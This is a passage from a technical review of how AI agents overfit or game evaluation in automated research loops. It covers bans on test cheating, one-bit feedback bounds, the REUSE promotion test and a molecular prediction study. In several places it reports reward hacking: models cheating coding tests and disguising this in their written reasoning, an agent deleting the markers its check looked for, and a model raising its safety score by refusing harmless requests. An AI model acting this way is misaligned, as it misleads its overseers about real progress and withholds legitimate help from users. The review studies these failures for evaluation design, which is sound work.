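A ban may work less well when training rewards the banned behavior. Hu and colleagues trained four small models on coding tasks with prompts that described three ways to cheat the tests. The prompts ranged from requesting the cheats to prohibiting them. Prohibitions delayed and reduced cheating but did not prevent it. The models' written reasoning often hid or disguised what they were doing. Every prompt described the cheats, so these runs do not show whether omitting the descriptions would have helped. In separate runs, models that had already trained on documents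 about the testing software also learned to cheat, even though the prompt did not mention cheating.

Agents often recognize a shortcut without help. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and examined 681 runs in which agents used them. In 42.7% of those runs, the agent identified the shortcut in writing and presented it as a successful strategy. Withholding a rule against these shortcuts would not have hidden them, but an explicit ban would at least have made clear that they did not count as success.

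### Disclosing or withholding the list

A model that doesn't know about a ban wastes attempts on proposals that break it. This is a practical reason to disclose bans, and it fits Google's advice to state constraints in the prompt. If 40% of the model's proposals would break a hidden ban, a search limited to 60 proposals loses 24 of them. Disclosure also makes the limit clear, so a reviewer can tell a violation from an honest misunderstanding.

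The argument for withholding bans from the proposer is that precise wording reveals what is still allowed. The proposer can then look for a variant that the wording just misses, as GLM-5.2 did when it distinguished reading from running. A ban that describes an exploit also shows how to carry it out, and Vaid found that agents copied cheats even when the record labeled them as rejected.

The fixed-weight methods in SocioHack allow a rough comparison. IterPrompt, which showed the model the list, found fewer known loopholes than Best-of-N on the historical rules and in the invented worlds, but slightly more among the planted loopholes. This gives little support to the idea that a list guides a model to new exploits. However, the methods also differed in whether they worked in rounds, so we can't separate the effect of the list from that of repeated prompting. Roth and colleagues changed only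 the prompt, but their agents were not part of a search loop and the forbidden folder was plainly visible.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of showing the model a list of closed loopholes in a search loop. That would require enforcing the same patches in two sets of runs, showing the list in only one set, and comparing new exploits and wasted proposals. The claim that a visible list steers the model toward the next loophole is still an inference from how models respond to the wording of bans.

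Repairing the evaluator makes it less important whether the model is shown which loopholes are closed. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) has one model attack the evaluator and another patch it, while a third attempts the task honestly to check that the patch is not too strict. When the researchers instead checked patches against a single reference solution, the patching model blocked a legitimate way of loading compiled code along with the real exploits.

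*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) goes further by giving the attacker the evaluator's current code and letting it attack again after every accepted repair. An evaluator that withstands these attacks does not rely on secrecy, so disclosing its rules to the proposer carries less risk. However, this shows only that one attacker failed within a limited budget, and a more capable proposer might still find a loophole.

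## Replacing the score with one bit of feedback

A hardened evaluator closes loopholes, but a search can still overfit if the scores of earlier candidates reveal enough about the validation set. A designer can therefore limit how much each evaluation reveals. In the extreme case, the evaluator returns only one bit, which indicates whether a candidate beat the best one so far. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested this limit on agents that train machine-learning models.

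### How repeated checks wear out a holdout set

The idea comes from adaptive data analysis, which studies what happens to statistical guarantees when each analysis depends on the results of earlier ones on the same data. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) began this line of work. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) used a simulation to show how reusing a holdout set can inflate a classifier's score. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases, each with 10,000 random measurements and a random label that the measurements could not predict, so every classifier had a true accuracy of 50%. A simulated analyst kept the measurements that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training set. This classifier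 scored over 63% on the holdout set, because the analyst had already used that set to check individual measurements and decide which to keep.

The same paper describes Thresholdout, a safer way to reuse a holdout set. It compares a classifier's scores on the training and holdout sets. If the scores are close, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns very little about the holdout set. Otherwise, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. In the simulation, this prevented the overfitting.

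Dwork and colleagues also give a simpler counting argument. If everything an analyst has learned from a data set fits in $k$ bits, the analyst has at most $2^k$ possible next steps. If each of these steps, chosen in advance, would have a probability of at most $\beta$ of giving a misleading result, then the step the analyst actually takes has a probability of at most $2^k\beta$ of doing so. For an average over independent cases, $\beta$ shrinks exponentially as the number of cases grows, so a large data set can support many bits of feedback.

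*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) applies this kind of reasoning to machine-learning competitions, in which teams repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Its method, also called the Ladder, releases a new, rounded score only if a submission beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise, it repeats the old score. With exact scores, a determined team can produce an error proportional to $\sqrt{q/n}$, where $q$ is the number of submissions and $n$ the number of cases, so four times as many submissions double the error. The Ladder's worst-case error grows as $(\log q / n)^{1/3}$, so additional submissions barely increase it.

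Blum and Hardt attacked both exact scoring and the Ladder by submitting random answers and combining the successful ones in a majority vote. Exact scores on 4,000 hidden labels soon became badly inflated, while the Ladder's scores stayed close to the truth. They also replayed 1,785 submissions from a real competition, and the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as exact scores. That competition had little overfitting to prevent, so the replay shows only that the Ladder does little harm.

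*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack on the method that causes severe overfitting when the leaderboard uses few cases. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) adds randomness to the method, which reduces the worst-case error from the order of $1/n^{1/3}$ to $1/n^{0.4}$.

### The description-length bound

Bertran and colleagues use a general form of the counting argument. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every possible message $m$ satisfies

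$$\left|\hat{R}(h_m) - R(h_m)\right| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

A message is all the information the search receives from the validation set, and $|\mathcal{M}|$ is the number of possible messages. After message $m$, the search would produce candidate $h_m$, whose average error is $\hat{R}(h_m)$ on the validation set and $R(h_m)$ on new cases from the same source. The validation set has $n$ independent cases, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. The error on each case must lie between 0 and 1.

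To see why the bound holds, suppose the training data and all random seeds are fixed. The proposer's behavior then depends only on the answers it receives. Someone could in principle run it once for every possible sequence of answers and list every candidate it would produce, without looking at the validation set. For any one candidate on that list, the validation set is fresh data, so a large gap between its two error rates is unlikely. The term $|\mathcal{M}|$ accounts for the largest gap anywhere on the list. The real search returns a candidate from the list, so the bound applies to that candidate.

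In the one-bit version of the Ladder, the evaluator stores the best score privately. It answers "improved" if a new candidate beats that score by any amount and "not improved" otherwise. The search stops after $T$ queries or $K$ improvements, and the designer must fix both limits in advance. The first candidate always counts as an improvement because it has nothing to beat. To describe the record up to the $j$-th improvement, one therefore only needs to say which of the other $T-1$ queries produced the remaining $j-1$ improvements. The number of possibilities is

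$$N_j = \binom{T-1}{j-1}, \qquad \text{which gives the error bound} \qquad \varepsilon_j = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)}{2n}}.$$

The paper's example has 5,000 validation cases, 50 queries and at most seven improvements. It divides a 5% chance of failure equally among the seven, so $\delta_j = 0.05/7 \approx 0.00714$. At the seventh improvement, $\ln(2N_7/\delta_7)$ is about 22.1. Dividing by $2n = 10{,}000$ and taking the square root gives 0.047, or 4.7 percentage points.

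| Improvement | Possible records | Error bound (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2.4 |
| 2nd | 49 | 3.1 |
| 4th | 18,424 | 3.9 |
| 7th | 13,983,816 | 4.7 |

The bound therefore only doubles, even though the number of possible records rises to 14 million. It also grows slowly with the number of queries. Using 500 queries instead of 50 would raise the last figure to about 6.0 points. Four times as many validation cases would halve the bound.

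An accuracy on 5,000 cases can take 5,001 values, so 50 exact scores can form $5{,}001^{50}$ different records, far more than one-bit feedback allows. The same formula then gives a bound on overfitting of about 21 points. A search with exact scores will usually overfit much less than that, but this counting argument cannot guarantee it.

*Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (2026) uses a related idea for a loop that updates a coding agent's stored skills. Only accepted updates change those skills, so the paper's bound on the harm from reusing one validation set depends on how many updates the loop accepts. The paper then calculates how many validation cases the loop needs.

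### One bit compared with exact scores

Bertran and colleagues tested the one-bit ladder on eight tasks: predicting income from census data, classifying synthetic gene data, judging the sentiment of sentences, two image-classification tasks, a language model, an image generator, and a model that predicts which chatbot reply people prefer. Claude Opus, running in Claude Code, proposed the changes. Its instructions, titled "autoresearch", set up a loop like Karpathy's. The validation examples were outside the agent's workspace, so it could learn about them only through the evaluator.

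On all eight tasks, agents that received one bit per candidate did as well on holdout data as agents that received exact scores, or slightly better. The researchers ran each version three times per task, which is too few to establish small differences. They suggest that one bit was enough because agents mostly choose between quite different strategies, whose effects are large. The agents also had all the training data, so they could have set part of it aside to make more detailed measurements themselves.

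For the five classification tasks, the researchers calculated a tighter version of the bound. It uses the fact that an accuracy near 0% or 100% varies less by chance than one near 50%. These are the results for the final model in each one-bit search:

| Task | Validation cases | Accuracy | Largest likely error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 50,000 | 81.9% | 1.16 |
| Gene data | 20,000 | 74.9% | 2.07 |
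| Sentiment (SST-2) | 20,000 | 94.3% | 0.96 |
| Images (ImageNet) | 25,000 | 66.0% | 2.01 |
| Images (CIFAR-10) | 5,000 | 93.9% | 2.50 |

The gaps between validation and holdout accuracy ranged from 0.0 to 1.9 points, within these limits. The limits are also narrow enough to confirm that the best models were better than some of the earlier ones.

### How much ordinary searches overfit

The agents that saw exact scores barely overfitted either. They ran for up to several hundred rounds, and their validation and holdout results stayed close on all eight tasks. This is evidence against treating every reused benchmark as unreliable. Bertran and colleagues point to similar findings about human researchers. When other teams collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, scores fell, but most of the improvements between models carried over. A review of more than 100 competitions on the website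 Kaggle also found little sign of substantial overfitting.

One possible reason is that people, like these agents, use benchmarks to make coarse decisions. Blum and Hardt note that an analyst who checks only whether a new model scores well above the previous best is in effect following the Ladder.

The experiment indicates that one-bit feedback worsens results only slightly on these tasks. It cannot show how much overfitting the restriction prevents in practice, because there was almost none to prevent.

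Other searches have overfitted more. In discussing agents that work on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, *AIRA_2* (2026) argues that using the same validation set to guide a search and pick the winner inevitably leads to overfitting as the search gets longer. It also reports that agents game the scores they calculate for themselves and that programming errors can inflate those scores. Bertran's agents could not report their own scores, and their classification tasks had at least 5,000 validation cases.

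The tennis loop had only 942 matches and let its agents read them. If it had measured accuracy on 942 hidden matches instead, the bound would have been about 11 points after 50 queries and seven improvements, even with one-bit feedback. A designer with so little data needs a separate holdout set with any kind of feedback.

### The reproduction test

Bertran and colleagues also made the reverse argument. If a good result depends on a sound strategy, a short description of the strategy should be enough for someone else to repeat the result, but not if it depends on details of the validation set, because a short description should leave most of those out.

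After each search with exact scores, another Claude agent read the search's full record and summarized the strategy behind every improvement in at most 32 or 64 tokens. A new agent then received this summary and the training data, but not the validation data or any of the original code. It wrote its own training script and could not try different settings. A separate program scored the result.

For the sentiment task, one summary named a small pretrained language model and listed a few settings, such as the learning rate and batch size. The summary for the language-model task needed a dense private shorthand because the strategy had about 30 unusual choices. The researchers shortened this summary step by step and gave each version to five fresh agents. Agents performed about as well with 16 tokens as with longer versions, but much worse with 8, when the summary no longer included the batch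 size and two details of the architecture.

Across the eight tasks, agents with 32-token summaries matched the original result on 38 of 41 improvements. Agents with 64-token summaries had the same success rate. The three failures were two ImageNet models and one CIFAR-10 model, where the summaries left out too much.

The standard for a match was loose. The researchers accepted any result within 5% of the original in relative terms, so a model with 89.6% accuracy would match one with 94%. On the sentiment task, agents with an empty summary averaged 91.1% on holdout data, and the best model in the one-bit searches scored 94.3%. That gap is within the 5% margin, so an empty summary would probably have passed. Tasks with larger improvements, such as the gene data, therefore provide stronger evidence that the summaries conveyed the strategy.

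The formal guarantee for this test is also weak. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are so many possible 32-token messages that the bound is about 20 points on 5,000 cases. The researchers acknowledge that the bound is loose, since the summaries use a small part of the vocabulary in predictable ways. The bound also covers only the fresh agent's model, so a successful reproduction suggests, but doesn't formally guarantee, that the original model didn't overfit much.

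### Direct access to validation data

Bertran and colleagues deliberately caused overfitting to check that the reproduction test could detect it. They let the agents read individual validation examples and told them to maximize validation performance by any means. On some tasks, they also shrank the validation set or put errors in the labels. On CIFAR-10, for example, they used only 200 validation images, and about 10% of the labels were wrong.

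The agents trained on the validation examples, either directly or by mixing them into the training data. The researchers counted a model as overfitted if its validation result was better than its holdout result by a relative margin of more than 10%, and 38 of 102 improvements met this criterion. Fresh agents then tried to reproduce each model from a 128-token summary.

| Original model | Could not reproduce | Reproduced |
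|---|---|---|
| Overfitted | 38 | 0 |
| Did not overfit by this measure | 6 | 58 |

The test flagged every overfitted model and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64, or about 9%. At the same rates, if only 20 models in 1,000 were overfitted, the test would flag all 20 but also about 92 of the others, so fewer than one in five flagged models would actually be overfitted.

The experiment was also easy to pass, because the agents cheated by training on validation examples and the fresh agents had none to train on. Bertran and colleagues say they did not try to model every subtle kind of overuse. A short summary could still pass on a lucky random seed, like the one in Karpathy's progress chart, because a seed is only a few characters long. The bound allows for this, because choosing the best of a few hundred seeds conveys only eight or nine bits, which limits how much the choice can inflate a score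 on a large validation set.

### Information that bypasses the single bit

The guarantee applies only if the proposer learns nothing about the validation set except the bits. A language model may have seen a public benchmark during its own training. Bertran and colleagues give two reasons to think this did not drive their results: the agents improved over many rounds instead of starting with their best model, and very short summaries failed. For ImageNet, they also banned pretrained models, which might have been trained on the validation images. They accept that these precautions do not settle the question and suggest using data collected after the language model's training ended.

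Their holdout sets may not reveal this problem either. For the classification tasks that use public benchmarks, the researchers made the validation and holdout sets by splitting the standard evaluation data in half. People have spent years tuning methods on some of those benchmarks, and Claude's training data probably includes the methods that worked. Any overfitting in those methods would raise scores on both halves, so the scores would still be similar.

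Ordinary features of a search loop can leak information too. An error message that quotes a validation example reveals much more than one bit. A designer who looks at the exact scores and then changes the instructions for the next run can also pass much more than one bit to the model.

*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of cases a Ladder leaderboard needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The same applies to parallel agents that share results if the evaluator keeps a separate best score for each. With five such agents, each allowed 50 queries and seven improvements, the bound on 5,000 cases rises from 4.7 to about 9 points. Using a single best score and a single budget for the whole team would keep it at 4.7.

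The limits on queries and improvements matter as much as the single bit. On a test with two possible labels, an agent that submits individual answers can still infer one label per query by changing one answer at a time, just as it could with exact scores. But if it is allowed at most seven improvements, it can correct only six answers this way after its first submission, which adds 0.12 percentage points on 5,000 cases. The original Ladder's margin would hide a change that small.

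One-bit feedback does not protect against a flawed evaluator, because the bound assumes that the same evaluator scores the new data. The reproduction test can miss such flaws too. For example, if the average leaves out crashed runs, crashing on the hard cases raises it. That instruction fits easily in a 32-token summary, so the test would pass the exploit as a sound strategy.

### Detailed feedback from other data

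Some searches do much better with more information, as Meta-Harness did when its proposer could read full traces. For text classification, *MoMHa* reports a best accuracy of 41.0% from scores alone and 57.0% from full traces, but these figures are so close to those for Meta-Harness that the two may not be independent evidence. A mathematical search with an exact check may have no hidden sample to overfit, so replacing its score with one bit would only remove useful information.

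A loop with enough data can give the proposer detailed feedback on one part of the data and very little on another. GEPA shows the proposer traces from its feedback set and uses the validation set only for scores. *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides its data similarly in a loop that improves the code around a software-engineering agent. The proposer can read every training run in full and try a draft on training tasks before submitting it. It receives only limited feedback from the validation set, namely the accuracy in each round, the names of the tasks that its last edit fixed or broke, whether those changes held on a second run, and how often its code caused errors.

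In one comparison, a proposer that could rewrite its own tools and instructions but could not try out its drafts never improved on the starting agent's validation accuracy. When it could run drafts on training tasks and get detailed feedback, the selected agent solved 41.1% of the test tasks, compared with 34.0% for the starting agent. The comparison used only one search per version, so part of the difference could be chance.

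Wang and colleagues also found that half of all changes in validation outcomes, from fail to pass or the reverse, disappeared when they ran the task again. With this much noise, a candidate may be marked "improved" only because it was lucky, and a proposer given only that bit cannot distinguish luck from a real improvement. Running each candidate several times before returning the bit would make it more reliable but take more compute.

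Their validation set had 50 tasks. The bound on 50 tasks is already about 19 points for a single candidate chosen in advance, so restricting the feedback could not have produced a useful guarantee. They measured the final results on 108 separate test tasks and 107 newer ones, most of them in programming languages the search had not used.

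## Reporting only which candidate was accepted

The one-bit ladder accepts a candidate that beats the previous best by any amount, so a candidate can get in by luck. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) combine restricted feedback with a stricter acceptance rule in a method called REUSE (Risk-controlled Evaluation Under Sequential Evolution). REUSE lets the designer cap the chance, at 5% for example, that the search ever accepts a candidate that is no better than its predecessor.

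The proposer works from development data, which it can inspect in detail. REUSE keeps a separate evaluation set for deciding which candidates to accept, and uses the same set in every round. After each round the proposer is told only which candidate, if any, replaced the current system. Sun and colleagues call a replacement a promotion. A promotion is false if the new system is no better than the one it replaced on the full range of cases that the evaluation set represents.

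*MAGNET* (Kim and Park, 2026) describes a loop that uses a single evaluation set to analyze errors, choose models and decide when to stop, and warns that this risks adaptive overfitting.

### Three sources of false promotion

Sun and colleagues name three ways in which a search can promote a candidate that is no better:

- Within-round selection: the best of several candidates in a round is likely to be one that got lucky.
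- Repeated testing: the more tests a search runs, the more likely it is that at least one gives a wrong answer.
- Adaptive dependence: later candidates depend on earlier results from the same evaluation set.

Selection and repeated testing would cause errors even if every round used new data, and standard corrections for multiple tests deal with both. Those corrections assume that nobody used the evaluation set to choose which candidates to test, so they do not cover adaptive dependence.

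This dependence remains even when the scores are withheld, because the promotions still reveal information about the evaluation set. Sun and colleagues prove this with a hypothetical proposer that gives each candidate a small real improvement and a meaningless random feature. Some of these features happen to score well on the evaluation set, and the promotions reveal which ones. The proposer then submits a last candidate whose only change is to add each of those features a second time. If each of $P$ features looks $a$ standard errors better than it is, together they look about $a\sqrt{P}$ standard errors better. Nine features at three standard errors each would make a worthless change look nine standard errors better. The proof covers a class of simple threshold rules with graded scores, and it shows that such rules must require stronger evidence as promotions accumulate.

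### The paired sign test

REUSE runs the candidate and the current system on the same cases. When each case is simply passed or failed, only the cases on which the two systems differ matter. Let $n_+$ be the number that only the candidate passes, $n_-$ the number that only the current system passes, and $M = n_+ + n_-$. If the candidate is no better, its chance of winning each of these $M$ cases is at most one half. The probability of winning at least $n_+$ of them by luck is then at most

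$$\pi = 2^{-M}\sum_{k=n_+}^{M}\binom{M}{k}.$$

Suppose the evaluation set has 10,000 cases and the systems differ on 10% of them, so $M$ is 1,000. In a single test at the usual 5% level, the candidate would need to win 527 of the 1,000. REUSE requires more wins because the 5% has to cover the whole search.

### Dividing the error budget

REUSE builds on the counting argument behind the one-bit ladder. The evaluation set affects the search only through the promotion decisions, so each possible history of decisions leads to one particular current system and set of candidates. An ordinary test is valid for each comparison that could arise this way. REUSE gives each comparison a small share of the total error, so the bound on total error holds whichever history the search follows.

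With $K$ candidates a round and an overall error of $\alpha$, each comparison at round $t$ after $p$ promotions gets

$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)} \cdot \frac{1}{K^{p+1}\binom{t-1}{p}}.$$

The factor $t(t+1)$ spreads the budget over the rounds, and $(p+1)(p+2)$ spreads it over the possible numbers of promotions. The shares add up to at most $\alpha$ however long the search runs, so the designer does not have to fix the number of rounds in advance. The binomial coefficient counts the ways to place $p$ promotions among the earlier rounds. Each promotion could have gone to any of $K$ candidates, which gives $K^p$, and the remaining factor of $K$ covers the candidates in the current round.

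REUSE spends half of each share on the sign test and half on a lower bound for the size of the gain. If the two systems differ on a fraction $d$ of $n$ cases, the smallest true gain that the test can reliably detect is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2d\,\ln(2/\delta_{t,p})}{n}}.$$

These are the results for an overall error of 0.05, eight candidates a round, 10,000 cases and 10% disagreement:

| Round | Earlier promotions | Possible histories | Error budget per comparison | Wins needed out of 1,000 | Smallest detectable gain |
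|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.0016 | 551 | 1.2 points |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 0.0000003 | 582 | 1.8 points |
| 100 | 5 | 2.3 trillion | $6 \times 10^{-21}$ | 648 | 3.1 points |

Promotions cause most of the increase, because each one multiplies the number of possible histories. Accepting many small improvements therefore makes later ones harder to accept.

The method needs a lot of data. With 100 cases and 10% disagreement, the systems differ on only ten cases. Even a candidate that wins all ten has a $\pi$ of about 0.00098, which is above the first sign test's threshold of 0.00078, so no candidate could pass.

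### The Covertype experiment

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on Covertype, a public data set for predicting the type of forest on a piece of land from features such as elevation and soil. In each of 200 rounds, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7 billion parameters, proposed up to eight changes to the settings of a standard classifier. They ran every method 30 times with an evaluation set of 2,000 cases and 30 times with 10,000. They counted a promotion as false if it brought no gain on another 50,000 cases that no method used.

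They compared REUSE with seven other rules. Best-of-K promotes the candidate with the largest gain on the evaluation set, however small. The SICA-style, DGM-style, Elite and Niche-elite versions use the same acceptance rule but imitate how existing systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine and AlphaEvolve, choose parents or show earlier work. The PACE-style version tests every candidate at the 5% level without correcting for the number of tests. The Bonferroni-style version divides the 5% equally among all 1,600 possible tests in a run. In all seven, the proposer saw scores from the evaluation set.

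| Method | Gain in accuracy, 2,000 cases | False promotions | Gain in accuracy, 10,000 cases | False promotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-K | 7.04 points | 75 of 390 (19.2%) | 7.19 points | 71 of 426 (16.7%) |
| SICA-style | 6.36 | 72 of 370 (19.5%) | 6.56 | 62 of 376 (16.5%) |
| DGM-style | 3.89 | 34 of 193 (17.6%) | 4.03 | 18 of 217 (8.3%) |
| Elite | 6.72 | 89 of 429 (20.7%) | 6.85 | 59 of 410 (14.4%) |
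| Niche-elite | 6.46 | 71 of 370 (19.2%) | 6.37 | 44 of 373 (11.8%) |
| PACE-style | 6.45 | 4 of 193 (2.1%) | 7.23 | 3 of 243 (1.2%) |
| Bonferroni-style | 2.35 | 0 of 38 | 6.90 | 0 of 194 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 0 of 97 | 7.19 | 0 of 177 |

REUSE made no false promotions, and its average gain was within 0.04 points of the best method at both sizes. The margin of error is wider than that, since the difference from best-of-K with 2,000 cases has a standard error of 0.25 points. Four runs also raised REUSE's average by gaining 9.7 to 10.8 points, while no run of any other method gained more than 7.44. The other 26 REUSE runs averaged about 6.5 points, and ten further runs with the same settings averaged 6.4.

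The false promotions did little harm on this task. With the smaller evaluation set, about one in five of best-of-K's promotions was false, yet its final systems were as accurate as REUSE's. The evaluation set overstated their total gain by only 0.43 points. This fits the finding by Bertran and colleagues that ordinary searches overfit very little. False promotions matter more if someone relies on the record of accepted changes, for example to decide which to copy into another system.

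A plain 5% test also removed most of the false promotions. The PACE-style version made only seven false promotions in 60 runs, although it offers no guarantee for a whole search. Some of these counts are uncertain because a change with no real effect would look harmful on the 50,000 cases about half the time.

### Why REUSE made more progress than the Bonferroni-style rule

The Bonferroni-style rule also made no false promotions, so the experiment does not show that counting histories was necessary to avoid them. REUSE's advantage was in accuracy, especially with 2,000 cases, and much of that advantage probably came from how it used the development data. It built up a draft on the 20,000 development cases and submitted it to the evaluation set only when the draft's lead on those cases was statistically convincing. In the ten further runs, it used the evaluation set only about four times per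 run.

With so few tests, each one can have a higher error level. If REUSE tests one draft at a time, $K$ is 1 and its first sign test has an error level of 0.00625. The Bonferroni-style rule gives every test about 0.00003. A draft can also combine several small improvements into one that is large enough to detect.

Sun and colleagues also ran a version of REUSE without the drafts, which tested the best candidate in every round. It made 30 promotions with 2,000 cases and 100 with 10,000. None was false, but the Bonferroni-style rule made more promotions in both settings. A fairer comparison would give that rule the same drafts.

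Another trial examined the effect of the test on the evaluation set alone. The researchers cut the development data to 500 cases and let weaker drafts through. REUSE rejected all nine drafts that were no better than the current system and made 47 promotions, none of them false. A version that accepted every draft made six false promotions in ten runs, though its final accuracy was similar. The evaluation test therefore caught errors that a small development set missed. It is unknown how many it would catch after screening on 20,000 cases.

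The lower bounds on the gains are valid but conservative. With 2,000 cases, summing them over the promotions guaranteed an average improvement of 0.92 points, while the measured improvement was 7.02. Directly comparing the final system with the starting one, using a separate 5% error budget, guaranteed 3.10 points. With 10,000 cases, the sum guaranteed 2.67 points and the direct comparison guaranteed 5.33, while the measured improvement was 7.19. The proposer never receives these bounds, because they reveal more about the evaluation set than the promotion decisions do.

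### What REUSE adds to the one-bit ladder

The bound for the one-bit ladder counts every possible sequence of answers, so it already accounts for the information in the promotion decisions. Sun and colleagues write that earlier methods, including the work of Bertran and colleagues, restrict feedback without accounting for that information, but this is wrong for the one-bit ladder.

The ladder limits the gap between the validation score and the true score of every accepted candidate. It does not guarantee that an accepted candidate is better than the one before, because a lead of a single case is enough to be accepted. Bertran and colleagues can confirm progress between two candidates only when the ranges around their scores do not overlap. REUSE guarantees with 95% probability that every promotion in the whole search is a real gain.

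REUSE can also detect smaller gains, because it compares the two systems case by case. Suppose a search has tested about 100 candidates, one at a time, on 10,000 cases and promoted five. Under the ladder's basic bound, with a limit of seven improvements, the next candidate would have to score about 7 points higher for the ranges to separate. REUSE could detect a true gain of about 2.6 points if the systems differ on 10% of cases. Bertran and colleagues also give a tighter bound that can halve the ranges when accuracy is high, which would remove much of this difference.

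The ladder's weaker acceptance rule helps exploration because it reports every apparent improvement to the proposer, including small real ones that REUSE would reject for lack of evidence. A designer who wants a good final system may prefer the ladder for this reason, but one who needs a reliable record of each change has more reason to use REUSE.

### One final test in molecular research

Another approach is to leave the feedback unrestricted and test the result afterward. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction*, using agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents improved programs that predict properties of molecules, such as how well a molecule dissolves or how quickly the liver clears it. The study covered 36 prediction tasks from the TDC, MoleculeNet and Polaris collections.

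The agents could change how the program describes molecules, edit the model's code or add outside data, each in a separate search. They received validation results after every trial, with about 100 trials per search on TDC and a target of 30 on the others. The researchers then froze the version with the best average validation score in each search, retrained it and scored it on test molecules whose answers had not been available during the search. Scores are relative gains over a strong starting program, so 0.04 means 4% better.

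| Collection | What the agents changed | Gain on validation data | Gain on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDC (22 tasks) | Molecule descriptions | 0.013 | 0.001 |
| TDC | Model code | 0.041 | 0.003 |
| TDC | Training data | 0.032 | 0.013 |
| MoleculeNet (10 tasks) | Molecule descriptions | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| MoleculeNet | Model code | 0.018 | 0.023 |
| MoleculeNet | Training data | 0.001 | 0.001 |
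| Polaris (4 tasks) | Molecule descriptions | 0.028 | −0.014 |
| Polaris | Model code | 0.066 | 0.042 |
| Polaris | Training data | 0.022 | −0.019 |

Validation scores alone would have been misleading. On TDC, changes to the model code looked best on validation data but added almost nothing on test data. Ning and colleagues attribute this to choosing the luckiest of many trials on small validation sets, but their follow-up makes that explanation less certain. They scored seven versions from that search on the test data. The first had a validation gain of 0.021 and a test gain of −0.014, a gap of about 0.035. By the last, the gains had risen to 0.035 and 0.002. Both rose by about the same amount, so part of the gap may reflect a lasting difference between the validation and test molecules.

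On Polaris, outside data raised the validation score but lowered the test score. Ning and colleagues suggest that the added measurements came from laboratory tests unlike those in the test data. The average for Polaris covers only four tasks, and the main results have no margins of error, so small differences in the table could be due to chance.

A final test suits small data sets better than REUSE does, because it does not have to divide its allowed error rate among trillions of histories. With ten disagreements, a candidate can pass a single 5% test by winning nine. However, the test does not show which individual changes helped, and it comes too late to keep the search from building on changes that only appeared to help.

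### Errors that these tests cannot detect

The proposer in the Covertype experiment could only fill in eleven settings, so it could not alter the evaluator or store answers in code. An agent that can edit programs has more opportunities to do so, and three kinds of fault would defeat both REUSE and a single final test.

A sign test would not catch a tampered evaluator. At node 114 in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, an agent earned a perfect score by removing the markers that the check searched for. In a paired comparison, that agent would win many cases and lose few, so the sign test would strongly favor it. Testing on new cases would not help, because the check would fail on them in the same way.

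A leaked evaluation set is another problem. REUSE assumes that the evaluation set is independent of everything the proposer starts with or learns, apart from the promotion decisions. If the answers are in the proposer's training data or in a file it can open, the proposer can pass thousands of cases from memory. In the molecular study, agents that looked for outside data proposed three sources that contained between 64% and 89% of the test molecules for a task. A filter outside the agents' control rejected all three. Without it, the final test would have partly measured memory. But the filter accepted the Polaris data that later lowered the test score, so removing known molecules does not ensure that the rest are suitable.

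The score can also measure the wrong thing. In the automated alignment project, one model achieved a high safety score partly by refusing harmless requests. REUSE defines a real gain as a higher average score on new cases of the same kind, and this gain could meet that definition. Sun and colleagues propose extending the method to cover safety and cost along with the main score. That would have helped with the refusals only if one of the added measures counted them.
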